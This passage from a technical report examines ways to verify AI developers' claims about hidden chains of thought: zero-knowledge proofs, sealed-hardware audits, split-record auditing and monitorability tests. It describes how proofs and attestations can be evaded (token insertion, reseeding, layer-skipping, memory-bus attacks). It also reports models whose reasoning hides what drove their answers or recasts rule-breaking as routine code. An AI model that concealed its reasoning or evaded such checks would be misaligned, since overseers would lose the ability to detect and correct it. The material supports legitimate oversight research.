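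FlashProve is fast, but its proofs are limited. By default, each proof shows only that the one token following the passage was the model's top choice. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which most services use to vary their answers, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as complete. The passages are also only about half as long as the average chain of thought in the running example.

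*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, which lets many machines work at once. The proofs are small, about 83 KB for a 12-layer model. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, meaning that 128 numbers represent each token. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, so its proving time of about 14 minutes is a projection. NanoZK hides the weights and internal values from the verifier, and can also hide the prompt.

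Solberg's Sable covers whole replies, including random sampling, and proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself and cost about 6.4 cents. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and the statement it proves includes every token in the run, so it would not suit a developer that wants to keep its chains of thought private. An auditor already allowed to read the records could use it, provided the model's weights are public.

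| System | Run | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 s | — | — | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | — | Yes |
| NanoZK | One layer of width 128 | 94 s | About 6 KB | About 1.8 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |

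The rows are not a fair race, because the hardware differs and each system proves something different.

### Integers and floating-point numbers

Developers run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. A proof could reproduce every rounding step exactly, but Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) found in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that this could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Most systems therefore prove a run of an integer version of the model, which is usually not the version that answered the user.

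The two versions often choose different tokens. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Each token affects the tokens after it, so even a small rate of disagreement soon produces a different chain of thought. If positions were independent, a 30-token passage would match throughout only about 1% of the time at 86.3% agreement. An honest developer that served the original model could not prove most of its answers.

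A developer can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to its customers. Solberg's software for this generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once. The conversion can also change how a model reasons in writing. On 1,319 math problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original, so evidence about the integer version's reasoning is weak evidence about the original's.

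Accuracy depends on where the rounding occurs. Across nine models, Yoon and colleagues found that rounding the values computed during a run reduced accuracy more than rounding the weights. In several large models, one lookup table caused much of the loss, and making that table more precise almost eliminated the loss. Using fewer digits elsewhere did not reduce proving time proportionally.

Song raises a further objection to proving an integer version of a model that runs in floating point. If rounding sometimes prevents the developer from producing a proof, each failure depends on hidden values and so reveals something about them. Even one failure per million answers would give useful information to someone who could send a million requests.

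### How FlashProve-Next works

FlashProve-Next is meant to prove what the floating-point model did. Its only author, the independent researcher Liang Song, released it as a preprint in November 2026. It does not come from Anthropic, despite the name. Song has used Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to check many of the mathematical steps, but not the link between those steps and the code that builds the proofs.

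The developer first commits to the weights. It arranges them in rows and encodes each row with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the row as a polynomial and evaluates it at four times as many points as the row has numbers. Any two different rows then differ at at least about three-quarters of the points, so checking 123 random columns is enough to expose a false claim about the weights. The columns go into a Merkle tree, whose root forms part of a short public identifier for the model. The identifier also commits the developer to its hidden prompts, number formats and rule for choosing tokens.

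Repeatedly opening columns of the same table would eventually reveal the weights. FlashProve therefore limits each commitment to 688,127 batches of proofs. Song has the developer open the columns inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier learns that they match the root without seeing them. This removes the limit on the number of proofs.

While the model answers a user, software records the numbers that enter and leave each operation. When the answer is finished, the developer commits to the recorded numbers and proves only a random selection of steps. Steps that take more computation are more likely to be selected. In Song's first version, the recording cut generation speed by 53% to 85%. A later version reduced overall speed by 1% to 13% in tests on a larger model.

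The selection draws separately from three pools: the computation for reading the prompt, the computation for generating tokens, and the choice of each token. A single pool would make it easy to hide cheating in a short answer to a long prompt. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the model generates 500, generation accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

For each selected step, the proof calculates the exact result from the recorded inputs and the largest error that rounding alone could cause. Storing a number in a common 16-bit format can change it by up to about 0.4%, so an exact result of 100 might appear as anything from about 99.6 to 100.4. Each calculation starts from the recorded inputs for that step, so small errors do not build up from one layer to the next.

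Song tested these tolerances on two small models and found no false alarms in 392,928 honest steps. But the test required changing the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used software library. With the defaults, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of operation fell outside the tolerance, some by a factor of 31, so an honest developer who kept them could easily fail. Changing the settings slowed generation by only 1% to 3%. In simulations of cheating, the tolerances caught a substituted model and weights stored at lower precision.

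### A reply with 116 hidden tokens

Song's main demonstration used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. The run had an 11-token hidden prompt, a 15-token question, a 116-token hidden chain of thought and a 10-token answer. The model took 3.84 seconds to generate its reply. Proving the run took 3,878 seconds, or about 65 minutes, on a gaming graphics card. The proof was 150 MB, and an ordinary processor verified it in 12 seconds.

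Song had already spent 94 seconds committing to the model and about an hour proving that the commitment was well formed. These steps are needed only once per model. Proving the reply took about 1,010 times as long as generating it, and this step must be repeated for every answer.

The result is impressive for a proof that hides the weights, the prompt and the reasoning, but the model is tiny by commercial standards, and its chain of thought was about a seventeenth of the average length in the running example. Since the number of checks is fixed, longer replies should not take proportionally longer to prove. Song estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens would cover about 3.4 billion committed values, but this may be optimistic, since the 152-token demonstration already covered 5.25 billion.

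A later version of the system proved a reply from the same model in 570 seconds, including 450 seconds of processing on a more powerful card. The proof was 8 MiB and took 11 seconds to verify. This is not evidence that hidden reasoning can be proved in under ten minutes, because the model reached its token limit before it finished thinking, and the reply therefore contained no hidden reasoning. The run also used 153 checks instead of 315, and Song has not yet completed the argument that the new version is zero-knowledge.

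Even at the later version's speed, a proof takes about 103 times as long as the reply. Song suggests proving a random 1% of replies, which would roughly double the total computation. In the running example, a 1% sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of the tamer model's 390 chains of thought. The developer would have to commit to every run before learning which ones it must prove.

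### The default threshold of one half

By default, FlashProve-Next guarantees only that less than half of the computation in each pool was wrong and that fewer than half of the tokens broke the rule for choosing them. Song chose this level because a provider's usual ways of saving money affect nearly everything. Substituting a cheaper model, for instance, makes almost every step wrong.

The default uses 105 checks in each pool. If half the steps are wrong, each check halves the chance that the errors go undetected. It needs this many because a developer that derives its sample from its own hashes can keep trying new samples. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in a trillion. This takes 64 + 40 checks, and one more leaves room for other errors. If the challenge seed comes from outside, Song allows for fewer attempts and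 accepts a risk of 1 in a million, so 51 checks per pool are enough.

Stricter thresholds need more checks. The times below apply Song's estimates of the extra cost to the 65-minute demonstration.

| Share that may be wrong | Total checks | Estimated proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1.1 hours |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 2.1 hours |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.3 hours |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 7.1 hours |

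Song writes that a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still be accepted. This describes the formal guarantee, but the checks themselves are stricter. One failed check invalidates the proof, so a provider that replaced 49% of the tokens would have practically no chance of passing all 105 token checks. The scheme is weaker against smaller changes. If the provider replaced 10% of the tokens, a proof would pass about once in 64,000 attempts. This would take about six seconds at 10,000 attempts a second, the rate assumed earlier for searching Merkle roots.

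Changing the meaning of a chain of thought may take far fewer tokens. The developer in the savings-account example could insert six tokens near the start of a 2,000-token chain to turn the model away from the subject of the commission, then let the named model continue. All 105 token checks would miss the insertion about 73% of the time. The strictest threshold in the table uses 691 token checks, which would still all miss it about 13% of the time, and the developer could try again. Song lists this kind of tampering as something the system does not prevent.

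The random numbers used to choose each token depend partly on a value the developer supplies, so the developer could also rerun the model with different values until the model writes innocent reasoning. The developer could do the same under recomputation when it chose its own seeds. Every step of the run it kept would be valid, and Song's guarantee does not cover this either.

A developer could also skip computation by feeding a layer only zeros, because the layer then returns zeros and passes its own check. In one test, Song skipped every other layer this way and avoided 38% of the computation, but the original accounting recorded only 0.01% as wrong. Song now counts a step as wrong if any step it depends on, up to three levels back, is wrong. The 65-minute demonstration checked only one level back. A more elaborate version of the trick could still avoid about 70% of the work on earlier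 text, though nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers.

### What a valid proof leaves unknown

Even if the developer fixed all these weaknesses and proved every answer perfectly, the proofs for all 450 incriminating deliberations in the savings-account example would be valid, because the named model did write those words and then give that advice. Zero knowledge also guarantees that the verifier cannot tell these proofs from the other 999,550.

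The developer could also have used the hidden prompt to instruct the model to favour that bank and never mention the commission. The proof would show that the prompt had not changed since the developer committed to it, but would not reveal what it contained.

A commitment also doesn't show which model the weights belong to. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment if the weights are public, but if they are private, outsiders must rely on the developer's claim that the identifier belongs to the model it advertises or the one that evaluators tested. An embedded evaluator could help by checking that the weights it tested match the published identifier. Song also cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a model that looks large but contains weights that do almost nothing, and every proof from that model would still be correct.

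The proof establishes that the chain of thought was part of the input when the model wrote its answer, but not that the text influenced the answer, since a model may also reason in its internal activations without writing anything down.

### Proving a grader's verdict as well

To support a content claim, the developer would have to prove a second computation. It would commit to a grader and a rubric, run the grader on the hidden record, and prove that the verdict was "no plan to mislead". It would also have to prove that the grader's input was the same tokens that appear in the first proof. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) describes a related use of zero-knowledge proofs, in which a developer proves its model's results on performance and fairness tests without revealing the weights.

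The mismatch between integers and floating-point numbers matters less here. Customers never use the grader, so the parties can adopt its integer version as the official one and measure its accuracy. The grader's weights can also be public, so only the record has to stay hidden.

Sable's costs give a rough lower estimate. At its price per token, proving a 32-billion-parameter grader's verdict on 5,000 tokens (a 3,000-token rubric and a 2,000-token chain of thought) would cost about 8 cents per record, or $78,000 for all 1,000,000 records. The proving would take about 44 graphics processors running for a month. The $78,000 is nearly eight times the earlier estimate of $10,000 for the grading itself, and the proof would not be zero-knowledge.

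Hiding the record is far more expensive with present methods. If each verdict took 65 minutes, as in Song's demonstration, the month's records would occupy about 1,500 graphics cards for a month, even with a grader of only 600 million parameters. Such a small grader would probably miss many plans. Proving verdicts on only a random sample would reduce the cost proportionally. The sample of 250,000 records with a limit of 17 findings would cost about $19,500 at Sable's price.

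A zero-knowledge proof would not correct the grader's mistakes. In the earlier example of a log with 60 plans, the grader flagged 1,048 records, of which only 48 contained a plan. The developer's claim of fewer than 100 plans would be true, but the developer could prove only that the grader had flagged 1,048 records, and people would still have to read them.

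## Sealed hardware and split records

A trusted execution environment can run a grader over a developer's whole log and release only a count, using much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But the outsider has to trust the chip's maker and anyone who can physically reach the machine. Another approach is to split each record into pieces and show each auditor only a few.

### An audit inside a sealed machine

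*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit for a developer that won't share its model and an auditor that won't share its test questions. The same steps work for reasoning records once both sides agree on a grader.

The sealed machine starts from a public copy of its software and creates a pair of keys, keeping the private one inside. The chip then signs an attestation covering the software's hash and the public key. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they reviewed. The developer encrypts its 1,000,000 records so that only this machine can read them, and the auditor does the same with the grader.

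The program inside the sealed hardware recomputes the Merkle root from the decrypted records and stops if it differs from the published one. If the two match, the grader reads every record. The chip then signs a statement containing the root, the grader's hash and the number of records flagged, and the machine erases everything else.

In the savings-account example, the hypothetical grader would report 1,360 flags, most of them false. If the machine also released the ID numbers of the flagged records, people could read those conversations instead of a random sample of 30,000.

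Schnabl and colleagues also run the model that serves users inside sealed hardware. Each answer comes with an attestation that names the model, the prompt and the model's audit score. A developer could extend this to the chain of thought by having the chip sign each record as the model writes it. The tamer model's 390 substitutes would then lack a valid signature.

### What sealed hardware costs

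Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a graphics processor. It handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times excludes the cost of the enclave itself. At the prototype's price, grading the month's records with a 3,000-token rubric would cost $290,000.

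Graphics processors with built-in confidential computing add much less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that switching on the protection cut throughput by 15.0% for one model and 17.5% for a larger one. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed, with protection on. On Nvidia's newer B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of only 1% to 3% with well-tuned software, but 30% to 40% with standard software.

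The slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between chips; the calculations run at almost full speed. Each command from the main processor to a graphics processor takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In one synthetic test, a step that sent about 181 commands separately took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the software bundled those commands into one, the protection added only 4% to the step's time.

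A grader reads thousands of tokens and writes a short verdict. Asad and Grunseid list this pattern of long inputs and short outputs among the causes of the 30% to 40% throughput losses, because a model spread over several graphics processors has to exchange a lot of encrypted data while it processes the input. A grader that fits on one processor would avoid this. Even if throughput fell by 40%, grading the whole log would cost about $17,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $10,000.

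These tests measured speed, not security. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked, and their employer, Confidential.ai, may benefit from low figures. Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their tests without Secure Boot, which protects the software that starts the machine.

### How repeated questions can leak a record

Comparing two counts can reveal something about a single user. An auditor who asks how many plans there are in all 1,000,000 records, and then how many there are without record 48,213, learns whether that record contains one. An auditor who can write any question could also extract text. About 30 yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, are enough to find a nine-digit social security number.

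The simplest protection is a query limit. Both sides agree on the questions in advance, and the program rejects any others. A count between 0 and 1,000,000 carries at most about 20 bits of information, so one count a month can't reveal much, but a malicious grader could use those 20 bits to encode two-thirds of a social security number. The developer could insist that the machine release only "pass" or "fail", which is one bit.

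The program can also add random noise to the count. Under a standard called differential privacy, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. For a count, the program can meet this standard by drawing the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. If *ε* is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so the auditor would learn very little about record 48,213 from the two counts.

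The noise would change the count by less than 30 in either direction 95% of the time. A log with 60 flagged records would have less than a 1% chance of appearing to have 100 or more, and a log with 450 would still be easy to distinguish from one with 60. The sealed machine has to generate the noise, because otherwise the developer could choose a favourable number.

Even with noise, the auditor's questions need a limit, because asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers would shrink the typical error to about 1.4. Each answer adds to the privacy loss, so the program should keep a running total of *ε* and stop answering when it reaches an agreed maximum. The parties should also set that maximum per user, because someone with 100 conversations in the log has a combined *ε* of 10 after a single count, which gives them almost no protection.

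### What the chip's signature depends on

An attestation relies on the maker's keys, the chip's firmware and the chip's resistance to physical attack. The maker certifies each chip's signing key, so a dishonest maker, or a government able to compel a maker, could vouch for a fake machine. Faulty firmware may sign a false statement. Researchers published attacks on both the firmware and the physical protection in 2025 and 2026.

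Several attacks use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail, which researchers disclosed in October 2025, needed equipment costing less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). In some cases it extracted the secret attestation keys of fully updated Intel and AMD machines, and an attacker could also use such keys to defeat Nvidia's protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and another 2025 attack mainly to memory encryption that always produces the same scrambled text for the same data in the same location. It concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

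In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that blocks updates to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They used it to forge attestations on Intel's TDX system. The device costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access.

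After TEE.fail, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope, and Intel (2025) took the same position. This may be acceptable to a bank that rents servers from a cloud company with good physical security, but it is a serious gap in an audit of a developer on its own premises. The developer controls the building, so it could take its time installing the device and forge an attestation for a count of 60.

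Other attacks need no physical access. One called Fabricked let a malicious host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations, with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued firmware updates, but they help only if outsiders can tell that a machine has them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that an attacker could extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD chips using only software. With that secret, the attacker can pass off outdated firmware as current.

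The connection to the machine is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a user's program checked a genuine sealed machine but then sent its data to a different one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. For an audit, the flaw threatens the privacy of the records more than the accuracy of the count.

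Running the audit on several makers' chips would make a false result less likely, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, but it would also give an attacker more chances to steal the records. If each of three systems has an independent 10% chance of being broken, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are broken and no result is reliable, but a 27% chance that at least one leaks. The real benefit is probably smaller because the same attack can affect several makers' chips, as TEE.fail and DDRop did with Intel's and AMD's.

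*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse each machine to supplement the chip's own attestation. This would help most if the organisation were independent of the developer and kept the machine in its own locked room.

### A data centre that both sides control

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) applies the same idea to agreements between states. One state has to show another that its AI computing follows agreed rules, but neither trusts a machine on the other's territory. The two states therefore build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre together, preferably in a third country. Nothing goes in or out unless both agree, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if someone attacks the site.

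The state under inspection does its ordinary AI work in its own data centres, whose hardware both sides have examined. While the work runs, the chips or special devices on the network produce commitments to the code, inputs and outputs. The state later sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre. Machines there check the data against the commitments, run the other state's tests, release the results and delete everything else.

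*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides physically secure and that rerun parts of the declared computation. Power meters at the main data centres would help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. In the running example, a trusted cluster could rerun a random sample of records to look for chains of thought written by the tamer model, but the developer would have to move its weights to the cluster.

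Harack and colleagues think building a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately. The network devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Security is the main obstacle. They think no civilian AI data centre could now withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills, and that fixing this would take years.

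Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and expect the technical ones to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner. The five-year estimate seems optimistic for rival states, which would have to agree on a site, inspect every machine and trust each other's guards. A regulator and a developer could set up a few jointly guarded racks much faster, and those would be enough to grade a month's records.

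### Splitting a record among many auditors

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a way to limit how much of the reasoning any auditor can learn without confining the auditor to sealed hardware. A language model cuts each chain of thought into segments and arranges them in a five-level graph, from the overall goal down to single operations. Programs check arithmetic and similar steps, language models check simple judgements, and people check the hardest. Each auditor sees only its assigned segments, with no indication of which model wrote them.

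The auditors vote on each segment. Each auditor publishes a hash of their vote before anyone reveals a vote, so a lazy auditor can't copy the others. In the paper's example, 10% of auditors are malicious and always vote wrongly, and honest auditors are wrong 30% of the time. Each vote then has a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) of being right. If five auditors judge a segment, the majority is right about 73% of the time. The system gives each segment's result a weight and accepts the record if the weighted total passes a threshold, so errors on a few segments matter little.

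This rule works better for checking a long mathematical argument than for detecting deception. If one segment in 20 contains a plan to mislead, the record will still pass unless the threshold is very high. The auditors could instead reject a record when any segment fails, but false alarms would add up. If each segment had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 18% of 20-segment records without deception would be rejected.

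On 200 examples with known errors, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time. The best single model scored 67.7%, and a majority vote of models that read the whole record scored 68.7%. When Huang and colleagues flipped 20% of the votes on segments, TRUST fell to 63.4% and the majority vote to 61.4%. TRUST's lead over the majority vote thus shrank from 3.7 percentage points to 2.0, although they write that it widens as corruption increases.

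TRUST did less well in a test of bias. GPT-OSS-20B, judging alone, approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than another model's. TRUST removed this bias but was right only 34.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B alone.

Huang and colleagues had 15 doctoral students audit reasoning about ten school mathematics problems. They graded the audits by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The students scored 0.77 by themselves and 0.89 as part of TRUST. When the researchers cut the text at random or into fixed lengths, TRUST's score fell to 0.40. Ten problems are too few for firm conclusions, but the drop suggests that badly cut text can easily mislead auditors.

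Cutting a record well takes five steps, and a general-purpose model can need 30 to 90 seconds for each. At that rate, the month's 1,000,000 records would take 42,000 to 125,000 hours to process, compared with the 100,000 hours people would need to read them all. Huang and colleagues suggest training a small model for the task.

The payments also work poorly when misconduct is rare. In the paper's example, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and may lose 8 for a wrong one, so an honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time averages 3 units per segment. If only 1 record in 10,000 contains a plan, an auditor who approves everything unread will average almost 6. Huang and colleagues propose planting segments with known errors to catch this. The planted segments would have to be common enough to make careless approval unprofitable.

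Splitting the record protects privacy only if the auditors don't pool what they see. If 10% of them collude and each segment goes to five auditors, the colluders will see about 41% of all segments. The model that splits the record needs access to all of it, so the developer must either run that model itself, which lets it cut the record in awkward places, or trust someone else with the full text.

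The greatest drawback of splitting a record is that nobody judges it as a whole. In the savings-account example, one segment might contain a note that a bank pays a commission, another a comparison of accounts that ends with choosing that bank's, and a third a proposal to "keep the focus on the welcome bonus". Each looks harmless alone, and a reader would need to see them together to recognize the plan to mislead. Splitting is therefore better for checking calculations and facts than for finding deception. To look for deception, a grader in sealed hardware can read the complete record without keeping a copy.

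### Agreeing on the grader

The outsider should write the first draft of the rubric, because the developer has a motive to define "a plan to mislead" narrowly. The developer can then object, and both sides can submit borderline examples, such as the line about the welcome bonus. Once they agree on verdicts, these examples become part of the rubric.

Both sides also need to inspect the grader's software before it runs, as Harack and colleagues recommend. The developer needs to check that it won't leak records, and the auditor needs to check that it won't skip any. But they can't tell from an AI grader's code which plans it will miss, so they also have to test it.

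One way to test the grader is to plant examples. People who have never seen the grader write records containing plans to mislead, and the sealed program mixes these with the real records but leaves them out of the final count. If the grader catches 59 out of 59 planted plans, the parties can exclude a miss rate above 5% at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the kinds of plan that people thought to write, so some examples should include text that tries to mislead the grader, such as an instruction to mark the record as harmless.

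Publishing the grader would make evasion easier. The developer could run it on every record before committing to the log and replace any it flags, or train its model until the grader flags nothing. Harack and colleagues warn that adversaries can "teach to the test" when standards are open, and advise states to keep at least part of their tests secret.

If the rubric were secret, nobody could tell what a count of 60 meant. The best compromise is probably to publish the rubric and keep the grader secret until the log is sealed. The auditor would publish the grader's hash in advance and load the encrypted program into the sealed machine after the developer had committed to its records. An independent reviewer could inspect the code on the developer's behalf. After the count, the auditor would release the grader so that anyone could test it, and use a new one the next month. The developer could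 still train its model against the published rubric, but would find it harder to exploit a particular grader's blind spots.

People may have to settle cases that the rubric doesn't cover. Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors read selected data inside the neutral data centre and send out one bit for each judgement. Assessors can't erase what they have read, so they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies for some years or, in extreme cases, live in isolation. For advice about savings accounts, a confidentiality agreement and a short ban on joining a competitor should be enough.

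## Whether the record shows the real reasoning

A grader in sealed hardware can count only the plans to mislead that a model wrote down. In the last version of the savings-account story, the commission influences 450 deliberations, but the model writes down a plan in only 60 of them. The other 390 records would pass every check described so far, because they are complete, unaltered and produced by the named model. Testing the faithfulness claim requires experiments on the model or facts about how its developer built and trained it.

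### Reasoning that a model has to write down

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that written reasoning gives developers a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehaviour. Their argument starts from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A later layer can send its result back to an earlier one only by helping to write a token that the model then reads as input. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text. People can usually read that text because the model first learned to write by imitating them.

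Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model planning a complicated cyberattack probably needs to write out its reasoning. A model answering an easy question may do so from habit, and the text need not reflect what decided the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text to reach the answer. When they didn't need it, the text could be an after-the-fact rationalisation.

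The savings-account advice is one of the easy questions because noticing a commission and favouring the bank that pays it takes hardly any reasoning. The model doesn't need to write that reasoning down. A low count of written plans is better evidence against elaborate deception, such as keeping a false story consistent over a long negotiation. Korbak and colleagues concede that even then, a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. Models can also sometimes evade the people or programs that read their reasoning.

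Schulz proposes a two-part argument that doesn't require the whole chain of thought to be faithful. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a particular harm without its chain of thought. The developer then shows that a monitor (a person or program that reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour) would catch the reasoning that makes the harm possible. The first part is hard to test, because a model denied its chain of thought may reason in its answer instead or deliberately underperform. The argument fails for biased financial advice, because a model can give such advice without writing any reasoning.

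### Experiments on faithfulness and monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers (Guan et al., 2025) use three kinds of tests to measure monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what a model is doing or intends. An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the reader can tell that the change affected the answer. A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and checks whether the reader can identify the steps. An outcome-property test checks whether the reader can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

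The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases the reader catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases the reader clears. A reader who catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A reader who never flags anything scores zero.

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that reading the chain of thought worked far better than reading only a model's actions and outputs, and that longer chains were easier to monitor. Their tests also caught simple models that the researchers had trained to obscure their reasoning. But a critique on LessWrong, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open …*, argues that only the outcome-property tests show how useful monitoring is for detecting misbehaviour, and that the intervention tests show at best how well a model communicates the factors that affect its answers.

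An auditor could test the savings-account claim by sending the model the same questions with and without the commission in the prompt. Suppose all 450 affected deliberations are among 20,000 conversations about savings accounts. The commission then raises the share of answers that recommend the bank by 2.25 percentage points, while only 0.3% of the chains of thought contain an explicit plan. If the model would recommend the bank half the time without the commission, the auditor would need about 10,700 runs with the commission and as many without it for a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The gap between 2.25% and 0.3% would show that most of the commission's influence is missing from the chains of thought.

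The auditor needs the raw chain of thought to calculate the second figure. OpenAI has released the scoring code and some of its tests, but not those that rely on private or restricted data. Anyone can run the released tests on a model that returns its full reasoning, as DeepSeek's do. An ordinary customer using OpenAI's hosted models could test only summaries of the reasoning.

### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

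When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Before Astra, OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* had called models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with Sol as the monitor, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

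The gap did not close on "Patient Opinion", one of two tests that use health questions. A change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". This closely resembles the 390 cases in which the commission goes unmentioned. On coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment.

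A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers on two tests more often acknowledged the information that OpenAI had added. In general, a monitor that saw everything did worse with Astra.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests before release. Without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute also asked the models to follow rules about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. In OpenAI's version of this test, on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the figures were 60.9% and 16.1%. These results are worrying because a model that can follow such rules might also be able to keep incriminating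 passages out of its reasoning.

The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute estimate. It had little time, did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and makes no claim about overall monitorability. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, by LessWrong user MBaert (2026), reports a separate test that found a roughly fourfold increase over Sol in what Astra could do without written reasoning. That increase is smaller than the institute's figures imply, but still large. If either estimate is about right, many tasks that recently required written reasoning no longer do.

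OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested the model was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. It promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI didn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell when the company has reached it.

### How training can make the text less informative

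Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most reward. Suppose a coding task is impossible to do honestly, and the developer gives 1 point for passing the tests but deducts half a point if the model admits to cheating in its chain of thought. A model that gives up gets nothing, one that cheats and admits it gets half a point, and one that cheats without mentioning it gets the full point. The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but it trains the model to leave the cheating out of its chain of thought.

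Pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may make its reasoning more pleasing too. A developer might also use a monitor to find tasks that reward cheating, fix those tasks and train again. Over several rounds, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. Even without such pressure, heavy training on results alone may make the reasoning less readable as English.

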